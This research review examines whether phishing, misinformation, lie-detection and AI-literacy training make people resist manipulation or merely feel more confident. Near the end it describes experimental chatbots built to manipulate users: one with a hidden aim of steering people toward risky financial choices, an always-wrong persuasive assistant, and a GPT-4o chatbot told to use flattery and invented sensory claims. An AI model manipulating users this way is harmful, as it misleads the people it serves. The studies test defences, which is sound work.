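Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, its 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups. One group saw only an error message after clicking on an email. Each of the other four saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or adapted to that email. Employees also received the emails in different orders, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the lessons from that of the emails.

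Everyone had to take the annual course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group and instead compared people by how long ago they had taken it. If the course helped and people gradually forgot it, those who had just finished it should have clicked least, but they clicked about as often as everyone else. Each additional 30 days since the course was associated with only 0.2% lower odds of clicking. This rules out a benefit that fades noticeably over the year. A benefit that never fades would fit these results, but earlier studies found that people lose what they learn from such courses within months.

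Embedded training did slightly better. The click rates in the table below are simple averages over the ten emails, calculated from Ho and colleagues' figures.

| What people saw after clicking | Average click rate | Lessons completed | Median time on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 13.8% | – | – |
| General advice page | 12.2% | 32.6% | 7 seconds |
| General interactive exercise | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0 seconds |
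| Adapted advice page | 12.0% | 24.2% | 10 seconds |
| Adapted interactive exercise | 12.1% | 23.5% | 6 seconds |

On average, the groups given lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group given none. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The type of lesson hardly mattered.

The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it would see its click rate fall by 29 percentage points even if the course taught nothing. Researchers who track click rates over time without an untrained group can easily mistake such a drop for an effect of training. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

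The 1.7-point difference measures the effect of the whole programme, not the effect of a lesson on someone who sees it. Only about one in ten employees clicked in a typical month, so most people in the training groups had not yet had a lesson when most of the emails arrived. If about 30% had seen one by the time of an average email, the lessons would have had to reduce those people's clicking by nearly 6 points to produce the 1.7-point difference overall. The employer still gets only the 1.7-point benefit, because in embedded training employees get a lesson only after they click.

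### Completing a lesson and being assigned one

Even the people who saw a lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Some of the shortest times may be errors, because certain browser settings block the timer. People completed their first lesson about as rarely as later ones (23% versus 24%), so they do not seem to have simply grown tired of the training.

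People who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received one but didn't complete it. However, the trial randomly assigned people to lessons, not to finishing them, and someone who works through a security exercise during a hospital shift may already be unusually careful. The difference therefore doesn't establish that employers should make everyone finish the exercise.

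Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed the advice pages did not click significantly less. If completing a lesson were only a sign of carefulness, both kinds of lesson should have shown the same pattern. This is some, but not decisive, evidence that the exercise itself taught people something. People had to answer every question to complete an exercise, but only had to press a button to complete an advice page, so those who completed the exercise may have been more conscientious.

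Each additional advice page that someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later phishing email. The pages might have made people careless, but self-selection could also explain the result, because people could complete several pages only if they fell for several emails. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but this may not have removed all of the difference between people who are easy to fool and people who aren't.

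### The case for false security

A randomised comparison provides better evidence that embedded training can backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they took a dangerous action, such as entering their password on a fake website. The page explained that the email had been a test, but nobody had to read it.

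The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times in the other half. They also took more dangerous actions (2,730 compared with 2,155), or roughly 4.6% per email compared with 3.7%. The difference is less than one percentage point, but it means about a quarter more dangerous actions. Because the trial used random assignment, self-selection is an unlikely explanation.

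Lain and colleagues suggest that the training page may have given people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees after the experiment and received 151 complete replies. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said they had felt the company was protecting them from bad emails.

This is weak support because most people who received the questionnaire did not complete it, and the researchers do not report whether those who felt safe clicked more. Other explanations are also possible. For example, employees who saw the page learned that they had only failed a test, while some who didn't see it may have believed they had fallen for a real attack and become more careful.

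Feeling protected by an employer is also different from being confident in one's own resistance. Someone might expect to fall for many phishing emails but not worry, because they trust the IT department to deal with the consequences. They could predict accurately how often they click, and so have a calibration gap of zero, even though misplaced trust in the company's defences makes them click more. A trial that measured only people's confidence in their own resistance would not detect this false security.

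*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 19,341 university employees, who received 17 rounds of simulated phishing between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this difference seems to arise because some employees were more likely to click in general. The researchers estimate that clicking on an email and seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

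The increase was 8.0 points among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson and 6.9 points among those who left within ten seconds or let the page time out. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no penalty emboldens people by teaching them that clicking is harmless, but they did not measure how safe or confident anyone felt. Everyone who clicked got a lesson, so the records cannot show what those people would have done without one.

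### Reminders instead of lessons

A later trial had more favourable results for embedded training, but not for its content. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, randomly assigned 4,554 employees of a Swiss company to nine groups and sent each person three phishing emails over six weeks. In one group, people who entered their login details saw a training page straight away. In another, they instead received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. A control group received no feedback.

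Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page (about one person) and 1.5% of those who received the threat (about two people). Training made little difference to the share who fell for exactly two emails (21.2%, compared with 23.6% in the control group), while the threat seemed to reduce it (14.0%). The training page and the threat did not differ significantly on the main measure, which was whether people entered their login details.

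Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. Their interviews with 25 employees fit this explanation. Almost none had gone through the training page, and some who had fallen for all three emails already knew the usual warning signs. They blamed the number of emails they had to get through. A reminder effect would also explain why the 2021 trial found no benefit, since its emails arrived much further apart, giving people more time to forget. However, the researchers never tested a reminder on its own, because every reminder came with either a lesson or a threat.

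The interviews also provide the most direct evidence of false security. Some interviewees thought that at least one of the tests had been a real attack and that the training page was part of the company's defences. One employee had failed two of the three tests but was sure they had never received a real phishing email at work. Lain and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, both in people's abilities and in the harmlessness of failing a test, though most of their examples concern the second belief. The interviewees were volunteers, and 20 of the 25 had failed at least two tests, so the interviews cannot show how common such beliefs are or whether training caused them.

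### Where training may help more

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested whole courses instead of lessons given after a mistake. They analysed 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Some had watched training videos, some had watched the videos and then done interactive exercises, and the rest had received no training. Within three months, each person received one simulated phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% after the videos, 10.4% after the videos and exercises, and 9.8% without training. Chance could easily produce these differences.

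The researchers also rated the difficulty of each email. Hard ones had few visible flaws and closely resembled the company's normal messages. People clicked on 15.0% of these, compared with 7.0% of the easy ones. Training seemed to reduce clicks on hard emails by over 9 percentage points more than on easy ones, and may even have increased clicks on the easy ones. If that pattern is real, training helps most against the most dangerous attacks. But the untrained group had only 462 people, of whom perhaps 170 received a hard email, so a few clicks could have produced the pattern.

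The design of the lesson may matter too. In the university records, Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 6 percentage points when the lesson had none of the features they looked for. The increase almost disappeared when the lesson encouraged people to report suspicious emails and also appealed to emotions or explained mental shortcuts. But each lesson accompanied one particular email, so some of the apparent effect of the lessons may be due to the emails.

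Warnings shown with the email had a much larger effect than any of these lessons. In their 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues put a notice above some of the simulated phishing emails saying that the email looked suspicious. Employees who saw no notice clicked 3,964 times, while groups of similar size clicked 1,427 times with a short notice and 1,289 times with a detailed one. The notices never appeared on legitimate emails that looked suspicious, so some employees may have learned that a notice meant a test. False alarms would probably make such warnings less effective in everyday use.

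A 2024 Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, found that training clearly improved knowledge and attitudes but changed behaviour only minimally.

### Confidence in spotting phishing

Laboratory studies have measured confidence more directly by asking people to judge whether emails are phishing or legitimate and say how sure they are. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019), in *Better Beware*, found that people were consistently overconfident about phishing emails. Their confidence matched their accuracy better for legitimate emails, except when they were completely certain.

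People's confidence still gives some indication of whether they are right. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) reports that people judging synthetic workplace emails were more confident when right than when wrong, for both phishing and legitimate emails. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (2018) describes earlier research in which more confident people were more accurate.

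These findings are compatible, because confidence can be informative and still too high. Suppose someone judges 60% of emails correctly and is 95% sure on average when right and 85% sure when wrong. Their lower confidence when wrong can help them choose which judgements to check again, but their average confidence of 91% is far above their accuracy. Knowing which judgements to doubt may also be useful outside the laboratory. In Canfield and colleagues' second experiment, people whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files on their home computers. Careful people might do better on both measures, so this does not show that better self-knowledge protected them.

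Lowering confidence does not necessarily help people catch more phishing. *Many phish in the 𝒞* (2022) compares standard training with other versions. One of the alternatives made people less confident and increased the rate at which they recognised safe emails by 15%, but had no significant effect on how well they recognised phishing.

Sorting emails in a laboratory is easier than noticing a phishing email at work, because people in the laboratory know to look for one. Employees who correctly judge how well they did on such a test may still be too optimistic if they use it to predict how often they will click on phishing emails at work. Comparing confidence with accuracy on the same test cannot measure that error.

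Rozema and Davis note that AI can write convincing phishing emails in bulk, without the bad grammar and other flaws that people learn to look for. They add that nobody knows whether training can prepare people for these emails. The field trials sent many employees standard templates rather than messages tailored to each recipient.

The closest evidence on AI-made attacks concerns phone scams. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to voice clips and judged whether each speaker was human or AI. Only 37.5% of their answers were correct, which is worse than guessing, yet 47% of participants said they were "very confident" in at least five of their answers. More than half said their confidence had fallen during the task, but many of their ratings stayed moderate or high. This is overconfidence about recognising AI, but not necessarily about resisting a scam. A person might mistake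 an AI voice for a human one and still refuse to hand over a password, and human callers can be scammers too.

### From emails to conversations

Judging by the phishing trials, people will probably skip voluntary lessons on resisting manipulative chatbots when they are busy. How persuasive a chatbot is may matter more than whether its users have had training, just as the choice of phishing email mattered more than the lesson. The trials also suggest testing people weeks after a warning. The warnings that halved AI persuasion in earlier experiments came immediately before the conversation, so they may have worked partly as reminders.

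Being too busy to pay attention may be a weaker explanation for why people are persuaded by chatbots. An employee can click on a phishing link within a second of opening an email, while someone discussing a decision with a chatbot reads and answers its arguments. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded nearly half of the students, even though they had been told to think critically. A reminder to pay attention might have helped many of the busy employees, but it may do less for someone who is already paying attention and finds the argument convincing.

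Feedback is also harder to give on AI manipulation. An employer running a phishing test knows which emails are fake and can tell people immediately when they make a mistake. A chatbot may influence someone gradually over many replies, some of them true and useful. There may be no single moment when the person should have stopped, and if they changed their mind, they may have been right to do so.

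Phishing trials provide little evidence about this problem because they mostly measure how often employees click on fake emails, not how often they mistakenly suspect honest ones. In Lain and colleagues' 2021 trial, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not tests, of which 3,531 were harmless. The researchers do not say whether the training page made such false alarms more common.

Companies also have defences against phishing that would be hard to copy for chatbot conversations. Many employees may receive the same phishing email, so a few alert people can protect the rest by reporting it. In the 2021 trial, about 10% of the reports of simulated attacks arrived within five minutes, early enough for an IT department to start blocking a real one. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private and different for each user, so there may be no colleague who sees the same message and reports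 it.

Ho and colleagues recommend spending more on technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These work even when the employee is fooled. No similar tool can recognise every misleading argument, but an organisation could require a second person to approve a large payment or an important medical decision, even if the first person is confident that a chatbot has not misled them.

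## What training does to confidence

Phishing trials measure how trained people behave but not how well they expected to do. Several other experiments have measured both confidence and performance, mostly in people judging news posts, suspects' denials or their own answers to test questions. In one, a game made people more confident and better at doubting false posts. In another, training made people more confident but less accurate. None had people estimate how often a manipulator would succeed against them, so the experiments test whether people are too sure of their judgements, which is related to, but not the same as, overconfidence in their own resistance.

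### More confidence after *Bad News*

*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) tested whether the game *Bad News* makes people more certain of their judgements. The study randomly assigned 196 people to play either *Bad News* or Tetris for 15 minutes. Before and after playing, everyone rated how reliable 18 invented Twitter posts that used the game's techniques were, and how confident they were in each rating, on seven-point scales.

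Among *Bad News* players, the average reliability rating fell by 0.45 points and confidence rose by 0.22. Among Tetris players, both fell, by 0.09 and 0.06 points. The effect of *Bad News* was 0.60 standard deviations on reliability ratings and 0.52 on confidence, so confidence rose about as much as the ratings improved. These results don't show whether the players were overconfident, because a confidence rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of correct answers.

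Greater confidence in a correct judgement is a success. Someone who rightly suspects a post but isn't sure may still share it, or may give in when a friend insists it is true. This is why inoculation researchers want people to become more certain, and in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who were more certain were harder to persuade. As with the calibration gap, extra confidence is a problem only if it exceeds the gain in accuracy.

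Basol and colleagues report that confidence rose only among the 71% of people whose reliability ratings had moved in the right direction. In that group, confidence rose by 0.31 points more with *Bad News* than with Tetris. Among everyone else, the difference was 0.14 points and was not statistically significant. But the second group was much smaller, and the gap between 0.31 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance, so some players may well have become more confident without learning anything.

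A bigger problem is that all 18 posts were misleading. In the invented example below, a player judges equal numbers of true and false headlines, and the game's only effect is to make the player more suspicious.

| Invented example | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines judged correctly | 60% | 75% |
| True headlines judged correctly | 80% | 65% |
| All headlines judged correctly | 70% | 70% |
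| Average confidence | 70% | 80% |

On the full set of headlines, this player went from perfect calibration to 10 points of overconfidence, but a researcher who tested the player only on false headlines would conclude that the game had reduced overconfidence from 10 points to 5. The same could have happened to real players, since *Bad News* has made people more suspicious of true news in some experiments. Basol and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the game helps people recognise real news.

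The researchers also conclude that the game increased people's confidence in their ability to resist misinformation, but they only asked how sure people were of each rating. They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they call for further research into whether people became more confident about the posts themselves or about their general ability to refute misinformation. General confidence is more worrying because it could make someone careless with a chatbot that uses none of the game's six techniques.

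### Training people to spot liars

Psychologists have studied lie detection for much longer than persuasive AI, and courses in lie detection, like courses on manipulation, teach people to look for telltale signs. The Reid Technique, an interrogation method popular in the United States, tells police to watch for signs such as averted eyes, slouching and long pauses. Its developers claim that trained investigators can tell truth from lies with 85% accuracy. *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations* (Kassin, 2006) reports that professionals average about 54% in experiments, barely better than guessing. Several of the visual signs the method teaches don't predict lying.

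In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong tested the effect of training in the Reid Technique. They had 16 people either commit a mock crime, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer, or do something similar but innocent. All 16 denied wrongdoing when questioned. Forty students, some of them trained in the technique, then watched recordings of the interviews. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones at judging who was lying, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgements.

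Because Kassin and Fong assigned the training at random, this is good evidence that a course can increase confidence without increasing skill. The size of the loss in accuracy is much less certain, with an estimate of 0.67 standard deviations and a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.30. The students also took a condensed version of a course meant for police officers.

*He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) used a similar test to compare 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario with 20 untrained students and 20 students who had received the training. Each person watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 10. The investigators were more confident than the students but no more accurate.

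Meissner and Kassin found that training and experience affected response bias but not discernment, making people more likely to judge a suspect deceitful but no better at telling liars from honest suspects. Kassin adds that investigators with more experience or special training were more likely to see guilt, but no more accurate than other investigators. A suspicious investigator catches more liars and may take this as proof of skill, overlooking the honest people they have also accused.

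The investigators' confidence is weaker evidence about training than the students' is, because people weren't randomly assigned to join the police. Confident people may be more likely to choose the job, or the job may reward those who sound sure. The training may also encourage confidence directly. According to the manual Kassin quotes, a successful interrogator needs "a great deal of inner confidence in his ability to detect truth or deception". An instructor who treats confidence as part of the skill could easily make trainees confident without teaching them to detect deception.

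Police work doesn't necessarily correct the error. An investigator who thinks a suspect is lying may begin an interrogation designed to obtain a confession, and innocent people sometimes confess. Kassin describes the case of Michael Crowe, a 14-year-old whose sister had been murdered. Detectives suspected him partly because they thought he showed too little emotion, and he confessed after intense interrogation. The authorities dropped the charges when his sister's blood turned up on a drifter's clothes. Without that evidence, the detectives could have taken his confession as proof that they had read him correctly.

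Other lie-detection courses do work. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported results for lies and true statements separately, it improved recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but made no clear difference to recognition of true statements (0.06).

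The best courses taught people to examine what a person said, such as how detailed and logically structured the account was. They improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for courses on body language and tone of voice. Fleeting facial expressions seem to be a particularly poor guide. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, by Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, randomly assigned 90 people to a course on recognising such expressions, a bogus course or no course. Those who took the real course were no better than the others at judging whether people in videos were telling the truth.

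The Reid Technique has had mixed results. Hauch and colleagues report that it greatly improved accuracy in a 2009 experiment by Blair, which used interviews from actual theft cases instead of mock crimes. Kassin and Fong's results therefore don't show that lie-detection training is generally harmful, or even that the Reid Technique always is.

Hauch and colleagues analysed accuracy but not confidence, so their results cannot show whether people become overconfident after an effective course. An investigator whose accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but who believed it was the advertised 85%, would be better at the job and badly overconfident.

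Training can also change people's judgements without giving them any useful information. In experiments by Masip and colleagues, described by Hauch and colleagues, some people learned supposed signs of lying and others supposed signs of honesty, but none of the signs worked. The first group became more inclined to call statements lies, and the second to call them true. If a course on manipulative chatbots taught the wrong signs, its trainees might similarly start to see manipulation everywhere and believe the course had made them better at detecting it.

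### AI literacy and overestimated test scores

AI literacy courses teach people how AI works rather than which signs to look for, but they might also make people feel more capable than they are. The closest evidence comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 246 people in the United States attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, they solved 13.0 but thought they had solved 16.5.

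Before they started, participants had also predicted that they would solve 16.0 problems with the AI's help. Working through all 20 problems therefore didn't make their estimates more realistic. Part of their error may have come from overestimating the AI rather than themselves. Afterwards, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts.

Fernandes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. To encourage honest reflection, they promised a bonus to people whose estimates were close to their real scores.

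| Group | Problems solved | Estimated number solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The bonus did not stop people from overestimating their scores. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites these experiments as evidence that AI can improve people's work while making them worse at judging it. The second experiment doesn't support that claim for the average overestimate, which was similar with and without AI because AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. But without AI, people with low scores overestimated much more than people with high scores, and AI reduced this difference.

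Participants who had used AI also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. They expected to do better than other participants but did not. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlations were weaker still for participants' ratings of how critically they could appraise AI (0.10 and 0.14) and how well they could use it (0.05 and 0.09).

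Nobody in these experiments took a course, so the results don't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues also point out that people with little knowledge may overrate their own literacy. Someone who generally thinks well of themselves would report high literacy and a high score, even if neither caused the other. In the first experiment, people rated their literacy after the test, so those who believed they had done well may have rated it higher. The chatbot was also meant to help, and overestimating a joint score on logic problems is quite different from underestimating a manipulator.

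The tutorial by Fan and colleagues raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy. This result and the correlation Fernandes and colleagues found make it plausible that literacy courses inflate confidence. But the tutorial also seemed to reduce persuasion, so some of the added confidence may have been justified.

Overconfidence might protect people when they are talking to a manipulative AI. Koch describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice that they should have taken. The same tendency would help them if the advice were bad. Koch also describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating its output. It therefore matters what people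 are confident about. People who trust their own knowledge of a subject may check the AI's claims, but those who trust their ability to notice manipulation may see no need to.

### How training could inflate confidence

A clear explanation can make people feel that they understand something better than they do. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, which Koch summarises, longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A well-made video about manipulation might have the same effect, though these experiments tested an AI's explanations, not lessons. Lessons also give people terms they can use to defend their judgements. The students trained by Kassin and Fong gave more reasons for their judgements than untrained students did, despite being less accurate. Having those reasons may have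 made them confident, but the experiment did not test this.

People also pick up confidence from others. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people became more confident in their own judgements when an AI expressed more confidence, and stayed more confident after the AI was gone. An instructor who sounds sure that the course works could plausibly affect trainees in the same way, and a manipulative chatbot could make its users more confident in their judgements while misleading them.

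Easy practice could be a particular problem for inoculation, which deliberately uses weakened examples of manipulation. Someone who spots the trick in nine out of ten cartoonish examples may expect to spot nine out of ten real attempts. That expectation could mislead them, since some emails in the hospital phishing trial fooled far more employees than others. None of the training experiments described here tested how the difficulty of practice examples affects confidence, so this explanation is a conjecture. A simple experiment could give two groups the same lesson, one with easy examples and the other with hard ones, followed by the same final test.

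Finally, people seldom find out which lies they have believed. An investigator may never learn that a suspect was innocent, and someone misled by a chatbot may never learn that its claims were false. They remember the attempts they caught, so their record looks better to them than it is. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, immediate feedback reduced the confidence people had picked up from the AI but did not eliminate it. This is the most direct evidence that feedback can correct inflated confidence, although the experiment studied ordinary decisions made with AI, not training against manipulation.

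Feedback improves skill less. In the four lie-detection studies where trainees learned only whether each judgement was right, Hauch and colleagues found that accuracy improved by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with most of the improvement coming from a single study. Telling trainees they were wrong doesn't necessarily teach them what they should have noticed, but it could still teach them how often they are wrong, which might be enough to make them more cautious.

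## Showing people their own failures and alerting them in the moment

Most awareness interventions leave people to decide when to be on guard, and people who overrate their resistance may decide too late or not at all. Two approaches might avoid this problem. One shows people proof that they were just fooled, so that they stop feeling immune. The other uses software that monitors a conversation and warns them when a manipulative message appears, however resistant they think they are.

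### The illusion of invulnerability

The illusion of invulnerability is the belief that misfortunes, including deception, mostly happen to other people. Perloff and Fetzer studied it in 1986 by looking at how people judge their own and others' risk of becoming victims. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Self–other judgments and perceived vulnerability to victimization* lists one attempt to repeat their work, by Hongye and Feldman in 2020, which only partly succeeded.

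In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tested whether people resist deceptive ads better once they no longer believe they are invulnerable to them. They used ads that rely on an expert's authority, and taught people to ask whether the person in the ad is a real authority or an actor dressed as one, and whether that person's expertise covers the product.

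In the first study, the lesson made ads with fake authorities less persuasive and ads with genuine ones more persuasive. A lesson that only made people suspicious would have made both less persuasive, so this one seems to have improved discernment, which games about false news have not reliably done. One reason for the difference may be that people practised on both kinds of ad, while *Bad News* players learn little about what true news looks like.

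The second study found that people also resisted misleading ads that had not appeared in the lesson. The resistance lasted, and it also appeared outside the laboratory.

In the third study, people who saw proof that a deceptive ad had just fooled them became the most resistant. Sagarin and colleagues conclude that a lesson needs to convince people both that the source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that the attempt could work on them personally. Showing that people in general are vulnerable isn't enough, presumably because each person can assume the warning is about someone else.

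A demonstration like this could narrow the calibration gap by making people expect to give in more often and actually give in less often. But people who feel vulnerable may still mispredict how often they will give in, and someone might go from feeling immune to feeling helpless. The evidence that resistance lasts and carries over to everyday life comes from the second study, so it supports the lesson more directly than it supports the demonstration.

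In *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, Coutinho and Sagarin (2007) tested the same idea on ads that falsely suggest a product is about to run out. They showed some first-year psychology students that such ads had misled them, and only told others that advertisers misuse scarcity. These students also learned two rules for telling honest scarcity claims from dishonest ones. Those shown proof of their own mistake found the later ads more manipulative and were substantially more resistant to them.

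The finding is promising, but the evidence is limited. Sagarin took part in both projects, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison between proving to people that they are vulnerable and merely telling them so. The 2007 result also concerns dishonest ads, so it doesn't show whether the students still trusted honest ones.

A lesson about one trick may also distract people from others. In two later experiments, an adapted version of the lesson on fake authorities helped people spot an unqualified celebrity, but made them more likely to miss a small footnote that limited the advertised discount to club members. General advice to read ads critically helped people spot both. A chatbot can use several techniques in the same conversation, so training that focuses on one memorable failure could leave people vulnerable to the other techniques.

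### Training with personal feedback

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of training against biased judgement, instructional videos and games that gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. By these minimum figures, the games' advantage shrank from about 13 percentage points to about 4, although minimums from different experiments give only a rough comparison.

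*Evidence That Training Can Improve Decision Making* (Morewedge, 2019) describes laboratory experiments with 1,076 people. Each person had a single session of 30 to 90 minutes covering three of six biases, and one of the six was the bias blind spot. Reducing the blind spot changes how people see themselves but doesn't by itself make them harder to manipulate.

A later experiment tested whether the training works when nobody mentions bias. Sellier et al. (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave 290 graduate students a game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their courses, without knowing it was part of the research. They had to decide whether a racing team should compete, a problem the researchers modelled on the decision to launch the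 space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Some students happened to be scheduled to play the game before the case, and others after it.

Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose to race, which was the worse option. The journal's abstract says 19% less likely, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* says 29%. Both figures would fit a drop from about 66% to 47%, which is 19 percentage points or 29% of the original rate. The effect was equally strong whether students solved the case 11 days or at least 43 days after the training.

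The trained students were also less confident in their choice than the untrained ones, whereas training in the Reid Technique made students more confident and less accurate. So training evidently doesn't have to inflate confidence, but Sellier et al. measured confidence in one business decision, not confidence in resisting influence.

The result could also mean that the training simply made students more hesitant. The right answer in this case was to hold back, so more hesitant students would have done better and felt less sure. The trained students wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing, which fits the idea that they searched less one-sidedly for support, but hesitant students might have done the same. A second case in which the bold choice was correct would help separate the two explanations. Writing for PsyPost, the researchers argue that the training didn't make people overcorrect,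 since more of them chose the best option, but they caution that this is a single field experiment and needs replication.

Sellier et al. attribute the games' large effects to personal feedback and practice. That is plausible, but games and videos also differ in other ways, such as how engaging they are, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of learning about one's own mistakes.

### When proof of failure teaches and when people explain it away

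People often find reasons to dismiss bad news about themselves. The students in the experiments by Pronin and colleagues could easily do this by blaming the test they had supposedly done badly on, or by assuming that the better-than-average effect described other people.

The demonstrations with advertisements were harder for students to explain away. Coutinho and Sagarin aimed to show students unambiguously that an ad had misled them, and immediately gave them a rule they could have used to avoid the mistake. People probably learn most from proof of their failure when they can't dispute it and can see what to do differently.

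Embedded phishing lessons also show people their own mistakes, yet the field trials found little benefit. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advertising studies. An experiment holds people's attention better than an employer's web page does, and most employees closed the lesson within seconds, so many may never have taken in what they had done wrong. Some also believed that the company's defences had protected them.

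People may be able to learn from someone else's failure instead of their own. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2021) found that watching someone else make decisions reduced several biases, including anchoring (the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees), and improved judgement more than practice did. People may find it easier to learn from watching another person misjudge a number because it doesn't embarrass them. Manipulation could be different, since someone who watches a stranger fall for a chatbot's manipulation can conclude that the stranger was gullible. Researchers could test this by showing some people their own failure and others a stranger's before everyone talks to a persuasive AI.

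The clearest way to prove to people that an AI system misled them is to use questions with a known answer. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, showing students the right answer after every conversation made the always-wrong assistant much less persuasive. Those students may have learned that they were easy to mislead, or only that this particular assistant was unreliable, which would not help them with the next chatbot. This method also doesn't work for conversations about politics or personal values, where there is no known answer to show people afterward.

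People who learn only afterwards that they were manipulated may also remain partly influenced. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half received alerts during the conversation. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's aim, and both groups then rated its advice less favourably. But people who had received no alerts still rated it more favourably than those who had. The researchers did not ask again about the belief the chatbot had promoted, so it is unclear whether the explanation also undid the change in belief.

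### AI Watchdog and the barking dog

AI Watchdog alerts people when manipulation seems to be happening, instead of preparing them in advance. A program checks each chatbot reply for five kinds of dark pattern, and an animated dog beside the chat barks when the program finds one. The dog names the suspected pattern and asks a question about the exchange, but doesn't tell the user what to decide.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues divided 150 Americans into five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation about social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies, each followed by a choice. In one, it warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. In others, it complimented the user's taste before making a suggestion, or claimed to remember the smell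 of bread.

One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups received live alerts. One could dismiss them at once, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Requiring a reply is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they can accept what an AI recommends.

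The ranges in the table are rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the researchers' averages and standard deviations without correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Group | Steered suggestions followed | Reduction, in percentage points | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 11.7 (2 to 21) | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 12.4 (2 to 23) | 10.7% |
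| Live alert | 53.7% | 18.0 (8 to 28) | 4.3% |
| Live alert with required reply | 63.0% | 8.7 (−1 to 18) | 0.7% |

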